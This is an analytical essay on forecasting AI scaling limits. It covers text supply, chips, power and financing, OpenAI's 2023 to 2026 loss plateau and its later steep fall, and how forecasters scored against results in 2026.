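Mathematics research is the example that best supports Yudkowsky. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems once loss reached about 0.76. Nothing in the loss figures indicated that this would happen, and people connected the two only afterwards.

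Kaplan's figures suggest that the prediction Yudkowsky found missing may not be possible in that form, since models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. A forecaster would have to name the tasks in advance and specify the later training and the length of the answers as well as the loss. Pachocki's forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 gives the loss but not the tasks. OpenAI can check when a model reaches that range, but people could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

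## Whether limits on data, compute and money can be dated

Another way to forecast a plateau is to estimate when developers will run short of text, chips, electricity or money for training. These are easier to count than concepts, and researchers know roughly how fast developers' use of each has been growing. Such a forecast gives a date by which scaling has to slow down. Progress may not slow at the same time, because developers can replace a scarce input with another or find methods that need less of it.

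### From web pages to a year

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known forecast of when training text will run out. Its 2024 revision estimates the supply in four steps.

1. Google's index, a stand-in for the searchable web, contains about 250 billion pages. The 95 per cent range is 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
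3. Much of this text is poor. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse.
4. Developers can train on the same text several times, which is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it.

The result is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets had around 10 trillion, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion after 4.2 years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of how much compute developers could afford. Their median year was also 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

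The date is less uncertain than the supply because demand grows so fast. Doubling the supply would postpone the date by only about nine months, and the whole sixteenfold range in step 2 corresponds to about three years. The wait is six years if training sets grow 1.9-fold a year, the low end of the researchers' range, and a little over three years if they grow threefold, the high end. The trend seems to have continued at first, since Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, used 36 and 40 trillion tokens.

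### Stretching the supply of text

The forecast assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The AI forecaster Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that mixture-of-experts models need far more. Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter best for its largest Llama 3 model, and a model that uses only 1/32 of its parameters for each token needs about six times as many, or 240 per active parameter. At that ratio, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ at Chinchilla's ratio. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers reach the smaller figure about a year and a half before the larger one.

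Nesov cites experiments in which training on the same text five times was nearly as good as having five times as much text, and up to 15 passes were still somewhat useful. A commenter objected that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A much larger collection may already repeat the same information in different texts, since a model would learn mostly the same things from descriptions of 10,000 different churches. If so, further passes would help less than the experiments suggest, and nobody seems to have tested this publicly at the scale of the leading models.

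Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026 have enough text, but that by 2028 developers would want about 4.5 times as much as they have, and by 2031 about 15 times. They could cover a fifteenfold shortage by training on the text four times and making the model four times larger than would otherwise be best. This may make the model only slightly worse. According to the refit of Hoffmann's experiments, a similar trade of data for size barely raised the loss, though that was for a model with enough new text.

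Developers can also use models to write new training text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Repeated training on such output can make a model's writing less like people's, and the evidence on the value of synthetic text was mixed. It worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a shift since then from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, meant to teach the abilities developers want.

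Reinforcement learning doesn't need new text, because the model produces its own attempts at a task. In 2025 Nesov doubted that it could take over from pretraining. In one set of experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The training had apparently made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Models have since solved open research problems, but their base models improved as well, so these results don't settle how much reinforcement learning can add. Developers also have to obtain suitable tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks.

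The forecast for text is therefore a reasonable estimate of when developers will have used most of the public web once or a few times. It doesn't show that gains from training will stop then, and Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome the shortage.

### Electricity, chips and delays

The table gives the main results of Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). For each limit, it shows the largest training run that would be possible in 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that developers were using to train leading models when the study came out.

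| Limit | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
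| Delays within training | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because training happens in steps, and each must finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets a developer process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, more text per step hardly reduces the number of steps needed.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It based its estimate of the power required on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and training would take three times as long. Together these reduce the power required by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the low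 ends of the ranges for electricity, chips and data are all below 2 × 10²⁹.

So far, construction has kept pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the first 5-gigawatt site would open around the end of 2028. Published plans imply slower growth in computing power, though companies may have others they haven't announced. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest one planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. That would be a doubling about every eleven months, compared with the seven months Epoch AI has found since August 2024.

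The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, a 20 per cent share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects progress to slow in that case but sees no reason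 for a "wall" in 2029, because companies would still be adding chips and could train new models on the ones they had.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors would therefore wait longer to see whether one expansion paid off before funding the next. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster that would be built by 2030 if trends continued would not exist until about 2035. Spending had not slowed in this way by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and Epoch AI's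 *AI scaling* now gives annual growth of threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

### What continued growth would cost

Nesov expects money to run short first. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Better chips account for some of that, but the cost of a system also rose about 2.35-fold a year. Extending that trend gives the following costs.

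| Year | Cost of a leading training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

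That date depends on the assumed annual growth rate. One commenter expected improvements in chip production and design to sustain growth of 1.56-fold a year, which moves the date to 2045. Epoch AI's latest estimate of how fast chips get cheaper, 1.49-fold a year, gives 2047. Nesov's later figures show a gentler slowdown, with compute rising from 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 (3.9-fold a year) and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031 (2.2-fold a year). On those figures, the run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would come about a year late.

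Revenue is still well short of these costs, but it is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Together, the two companies' latest figures equal about half the price of Nesov's 2028 system and a tenth of the price of the 2030 one. The comparison is rough, because a training system lasts several years and can do other work, while revenue also has to pay for staff and running models.

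Anthropic has been able to borrow against future revenue. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for it to lease, and the chip designer Broadcom partly guaranteed $30 billion of that. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and would be repaid last after a default, pays 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports this well for the next year or two, but less well for systems ten times as expensive, because lenders relied on larger companies to carry part of the risk.

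Capital spending at those larger companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has been growing about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing about 23 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of the year. The companies remain profitable, but beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending.

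Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the large cloud companies' capital spending at $777 billion in 2026. Another four years of 70 per cent growth would bring it to $6.5 trillion in 2030, about 6 per cent of the world's current annual output. Analysts expect about $1.2 trillion, with almost no growth after 2027. Their forecasts have been too low recently. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. If spending did level off, cheaper chips would still let the companies buy more computing power each year.

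### How much a slowdown delays

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and slows to 2.5-fold, the rate at which new chip capacity is growing. If compute grows g-fold each year, it takes ln F / ln g years to grow F-fold. The last column of the table shows the case where spending is flat and compute grows only because chips get cheaper.

| Increase in compute | Years at 5-fold | Years at 2.5-fold | Delay in years | Years at 1.49-fold |
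|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.3 |
| 25,000 times | 6.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 25.4 |

Counting from December 2026, a thousandfold increase would arrive in spring 2031 at the old rate and in mid-2034 at the new one. Halving the yearly factor makes every wait about 1.76 times as long. Using the wrong rate would therefore put a forecast off by about a year for the next tenfold increase, but by nearly five years for the 25,000-fold increase needed to get close to the loss floor, according to one fit of Hoffmann's experiments.

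### Getting more from the same compute

The main objection to dating a plateau this way is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year and growth in physical compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, growth in effective compute slows from 15-fold to 7.5-fold. That slowdown delays a thousandfold increase in effective compute by about eleven months, compared with more than three years if efficiency did not improve.

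Estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the compute needed for a given result falls about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's current best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This estimate measures how quickly others can match an existing level with less compute, and they may be able to train on the outputs of stronger models, which the company that first reaches a new level can't do.

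Even the middle estimates are hard to believe when extended over several years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if methods became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data. If so, efficiency depends partly on the supply of good text, and a shortage would slow growth in both.

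Some of the gain from better algorithms also depends on scale. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations, far beyond the experiments, gives a factor of more than 20,000. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress while compute is growing, and that apparent progress would slow if compute growth did. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so companies short of chips would make fewer such advances. The effect might take time to appear. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff.

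AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect, because the better methods they find can produce better AI researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, each further doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips, and if it less than doubles efficiency, each one takes longer. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Some forecasters think AI has already begun to speed up research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates for highly capable AI forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, mainly because of an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one company.

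A shortage of data, compute or money is weak evidence that loss or ability will plateau unless efficiency gains also slow. Analysts can project the supply of chips a few years ahead from factories and building sites, but they have no similar way to predict new methods that improve efficiency.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers or governments might also decide to scale more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, along with changes in investors' mood, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

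In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (making sure models behave as intended). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the work that leads to better models continued, because Anthropic kept running smaller experiments and other companies had made no such commitment.

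A longer pause by several companies could have a larger effect, depending on what it restricted. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would probably not work, because many past improvements became more valuable as compute grew.

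## The apparent plateau of 2023 to 2025 and the record of forecasts

Between 2022 and 2025 several people said scaling was ceasing to help, and OpenAI's loss barely moved for much of that time. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss records in late 2026, so anyone can now check those claims against measurements that were private at the time.

### What people said at the time

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that models larger than GPT-3 were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date and named no score that future models would fail to reach, so it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong.

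In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better than earlier models at coding. Within days, Reuters reported that Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. These claims were mostly about existing models. Neither outlet predicted that pretraining would never improve again, although headlines about the death of scaling made it sound that way.

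OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had tried the model early, said it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and found it a little better at everything. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o. Critics commonly complained that the improvement was too small for the price, which is a claim about the return per unit of compute.

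GPT-5 also disappointed people in August 2025, and some of them concluded that sceptics had been right all along. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two well-known sceptics, wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come round to their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. Their thesis is mainly about how slowly society absorbs a new technology, and the reception of a single model is poor evidence about that.

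### What OpenAI's loss record shows

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gives the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, estimating the date of the break between them from the data. They left out one further model that OpenAI had not released. In the best fit, the break comes in February 2026, and the loss falls by 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the 0.76 of the models that solved open mathematical problems would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

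The ratio of seven depends heavily on the starting point. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by almost nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the slope of 0.022 averages a steep decline with a flat stretch. A line that started at GPT-4 would be nearly level until the end of 2025, and dividing by a slope close to zero can give almost any ratio. A safer conclusion is that OpenAI's pretraining improved very little for almost three years and then improved a lot in one. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3.

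GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss on code was about 0.876, similar to that of GPT-5.5 and clearly lower than that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released more than nine months after GPT-4.5. Many people took GPT-4.5 as proof that gains from scaling had leveled off, but for about a year it predicted code better than its successors did.

The flat stretch may also be based on fewer training runs than it has data points. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief, probably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. If a company keeps improving one base model with reinforcement learning, its loss record will be flat no matter how much a larger model would have lowered the loss.

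The table compares the claims with what happened.

| Claim | What had supposedly levelled off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022 | Ability, especially reasoning and truthfulness | Test scores kept rising, and GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's |
| Sutskever, November 2024 | Gains from scaling up pretraining | True of most OpenAI models for about another 15 months |
| Critics of GPT-4.5, 2025 | Return per unit of compute | Probably right about that model, but not about the models of 2026 |

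Sutskever and the reporters accurately described OpenAI's difficulties two years before the company published the numbers. It was a mistake to infer from those difficulties that AI progress was ending. On most of Epoch AI's measures, progress accelerated in the middle of the apparent plateau because of reasoning models.

### Why Anthropic's curve is not on the same scale

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, fell more steadily than OpenAI's. The two curves can't show which company's models predict text better, because each company measures loss on its own code, which has its own minimum achievable loss. Their tokenizers may differ too, and O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ in size.

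The curves' shapes are easier to compare than their heights, because changing the tokenizer multiplies every loss on a given text by the same number, which rescales the curve without adding or removing a bend. The choice of text can affect the shape, since the kind of progress that came in 2026 may lower loss more on some code than on other code. Still, if pretraining in general had stopped working in 2023, Anthropic's curve should have gone flat too. It flattened less, which suggests that much of the flat stretch was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic did have a shorter pause, when three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss.

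### Could the bend be a measurement error?

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and a change of tokenizer could be one cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which would raise the loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change.

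If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on average, a loss of 0.91 for GPT-5.2 would correspond to about 0.87 on GPT-4's scale, which would mean that loss improved modestly during the flat stretch. But OpenAI changed tokenizers in 2024 and the steep fall at the end came in 2026, so that change can't explain the fall unless the company changed tokenizers again.

The small size of the held-out sample matters less here than it would in an opinion poll, because all 13 models are tested on the same text. A difficult file in the sample raises the loss of every model. The greater risk is that the sample comes from a few projects whose style later models learned unusually well. Loss on the sample would then fall faster than loss on code in general, and only measuring loss on other text would reveal this.

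The horizontal axis of METR's graph could also mislead, because it plots each model by the date OpenAI released it. GPT-4 had finished training about seven months before its release. If OpenAI shortened that wait during 2026, a year's progress might appear within nine months, and the slope would look a third steeper than it was. That error would be worth correcting, but it is far smaller than sevenfold. The surge of new mathematical results in 2026 is also some independent evidence that the models really had improved.

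### Two lost years and a catch-up

The simplest explanation of the real part of the bend is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. gw (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argues this in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break.

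gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That leaves five or six months between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to fix whatever had gone wrong, apply the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and train one or two larger models on computers it already had. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" rather than a certainty, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

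The long-run average fits this account. Loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best models of autumn 2026, or a little over 0.04 a year. On this reading, the slow years and the fast year are part of one trend with a delay in the middle.

### Did compute do it?

Standard scaling laws imply that a smooth increase in compute would produce a gradual slowdown, not a sudden bend. But compute could explain the size of the fall if OpenAI added little compute to pretraining for some years and then added a lot.

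Whether it could do so by itself depends on the floor. The table uses the exponent of 0.155 from Hoffmann's experiments to estimate how much more compute a developer would need to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. Those experiments used different text and much smaller models, so the figures are only a guide.

| Assumed loss floor for OpenAI's code | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 19 times |
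| 0.6 | about 70 times |
| 0.7 | about 3,200 times |

Nesov puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 65 times GPT-4's compute. If the floor is 0.6 or lower, that increase would be roughly enough for the improvement, without a breakthrough or help from AI. If the floor is 0.7, compute could account for only a small part of it.

GPT-4.5 fits the compute explanation less well. With a floor of 0.6 and ten times GPT-4's compute, it should have reached a loss of about 0.82 but reached only 0.876. Either something went wrong in its training, as gw's account would suggest, or extra compute reduced loss less under OpenAI's early 2025 methods than Hoffmann's exponent implies. Either way, OpenAI must have improved its methods before 2026, so compute was not the whole cause.

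Those methods may have been ordinary. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better text improved models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

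Two years of such improvements would have about the same effect as using 3.5 times as much compute, a useful addition to a large increase in the compute itself. The comparison is loose because Patel and Han judged their models by scores on fairly easy tests rather than by loss, and because private methods may have improved faster than public ones.

### Did AI speed up the research?

A more dramatic possibility is that AI systems were by then doing enough of the research to make pretraining improve faster. The most direct evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

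Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and METR warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One published graph shows Anthropic's capability index rising for a series of unnamed models. dprkay (2026) replotted it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well. METR had argued against explaining the rise by a jump alone. If dprkay is right, part of what looks like faster research is a one-off gain from a larger kind of model, which is much like gw's reading of OpenAI's loss.

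Even if METR's estimate is right and also applies to OpenAI, it is too small to explain the bend. Progress at twice the old rate would turn a fall of 0.022 a year into one of 0.044, not 0.156. The timing also fits poorly, because OpenAI must have done most of the research behind a model released in early 2026 during 2025, when AI systems were much less useful to researchers. AI assistance may have contributed to the later models, and would matter more for 2027 than for the bend.

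The evidence favours gw's explanation, with added compute as a large part of the catching up. It does so only moderately, because OpenAI has not published how much compute any of the 13 models used.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Cotra and Denain want OpenAI to release more data for this reason. The most useful addition would be the graph Raschka asked for, of loss against training compute. If the points from 2022 to 2026 lie on one smooth curve, compute is enough to explain the improvement. If the 2026 models lie well below the curve through the earlier ones, OpenAI's methods improved. Measuring loss again, per byte of text and on code from outside the company, would remove most of the worries about tokenizers and the small sample.

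Without those data, the next year of results will help show why the fall has been so steep. The fall should slow towards the average rate since GPT-4 once the backlog is gone if OpenAI was catching up, but stay steep or get steeper if AI-assisted research is the main cause. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, in about five months at the 2026 rate, about 17 months at the average rate since GPT-4, and nearly three years at the rate before the break.

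A slow year would be hard to interpret, however, because companies have begun to hold back on purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief. A few such pauses could flatten progress even if the returns to scaling had not fallen.

### Could anyone have known that the flat stretch would end?

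People inside OpenAI had much better evidence than anyone else. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the team behind that model judged progress by loss on held-out internal code, because models had often seen public test questions during training. OpenAI therefore knew from early 2025 that a loss of 0.876 on its code was possible. When later models had losses of around 0.91, the company could be sure that they had not reached the lowest achievable loss.

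That knowledge ruled out one kind of plateau but did not show when the flat stretch would end or how much further loss could fall. Someone at OpenAI in 2025 who knew that ten times the compute had lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.876, and who assumed that the training run was sound, could have estimated the floor from Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155. With that exponent, tenfold compute removes 30 per cent of the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor. If the drop of 0.034 was 30 per cent of the excess, the whole excess was 0.113 and the floor was about 0.80. OpenAI's later models achieved losses below that estimate.

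The same person could have chosen the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan's 2020 compute law. With that exponent, ten times as much compute removes only 11 per cent of the excess, and the floor comes out at about 0.60. Both calculations fitted the two results available in 2025 perfectly, but pretraining was nearly finished if the floor was 0.80 and had a long way to go if it was 0.60. The calculation of 0.80 failed because OpenAI's methods were about to get better, which no curve could have revealed.

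Outsiders had no loss figures, but they could look at other companies. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 partly to better pretraining, and said the improvement over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen. He was describing his own company's product and gave no measurements, but his remark was still a reason to suspect that OpenAI's difficulties were specific to OpenAI. An attentive observer in late 2025 could reasonably have thought that the flat stretch would probably end, but could not have said that it would end within three months.

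### How the forecasters did

Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do are easier to score than essays about whether progress has stalled, because they usually specify a test and a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with the results. He made some of them himself as a member of a forecasting panel. Others came from AI researchers and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events.

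| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
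| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two. He had also expected models to manage 6-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which looks about right. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most and AI researchers somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been fairly accurate to expect what those executives promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

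He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misread percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent roughly doubles a model's odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two-point gain, from 10 to 12 per cent, will be far too low.

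The five misses in the table are related, so they are not independent evidence. Reasoning models made performance in mathematics and programming, as well as revenue, grow faster than expected, and anyone who underestimated these models was likely to get the rest wrong too. Forecasters did better on things that change more slowly. Most expected little effect on employment and economic output by 2026, and Todd thinks they were right.

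Even forecasters who followed the field closely underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half of the rise she had expected for the whole year. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were long enough to test such a model.

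### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts three times in eight months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four, and lowered the horizon that such an AI would need from three years to one.

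In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, and that they were somewhat more confident in them because their methods had improved. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

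The main reason for the November revision was METR's estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large had a chance of less than 4 per cent. Such unlikely things do happen, but an estimate this surprising might also be wrong. If METR was six times as likely to report such a figure when the speed-up was real as when it was not, its report would raise a 4 per cent chance to only 20 per cent.

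Lifland and colleagues put more weight on the possibility that their model had been wrong, partly because several simple extrapolations they tried from recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, even without assuming any further speed-up. Nobody can score the new forecasts yet, but the sequence shows how quickly a careful group can move from slight changes and more confidence to a wholly different date. That is a reason to be cautious about the confidence attached to any single forecast.

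### What failed predictions of a plateau are worth

A natural objection to scoring the sceptics is that their past failures do not show that the next prediction of a plateau will fail. If scaling must eventually stop helping, people who predict the end every few years will be wrong until one of them is right.

The objection is correct, but the record can still help us judge the signs that people relied on. In 2022 and again with Orion, a disappointing model or weak results persuaded many people that gains were coming to a lasting end, and both times they were wrong. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such alarm is right would be 1 in 4. Counting the reports about Orion and the reception of GPT-4.5 separately would lower it to 1 in 5, but they concerned the same model. These odds are very rough, and they apply only to alarms based on disappointing results. Kaplan and colleagues used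 different evidence to calculate the breakdown of 2020-style scaling, and a warning based on a measured shortage of chips or text would also use different evidence.

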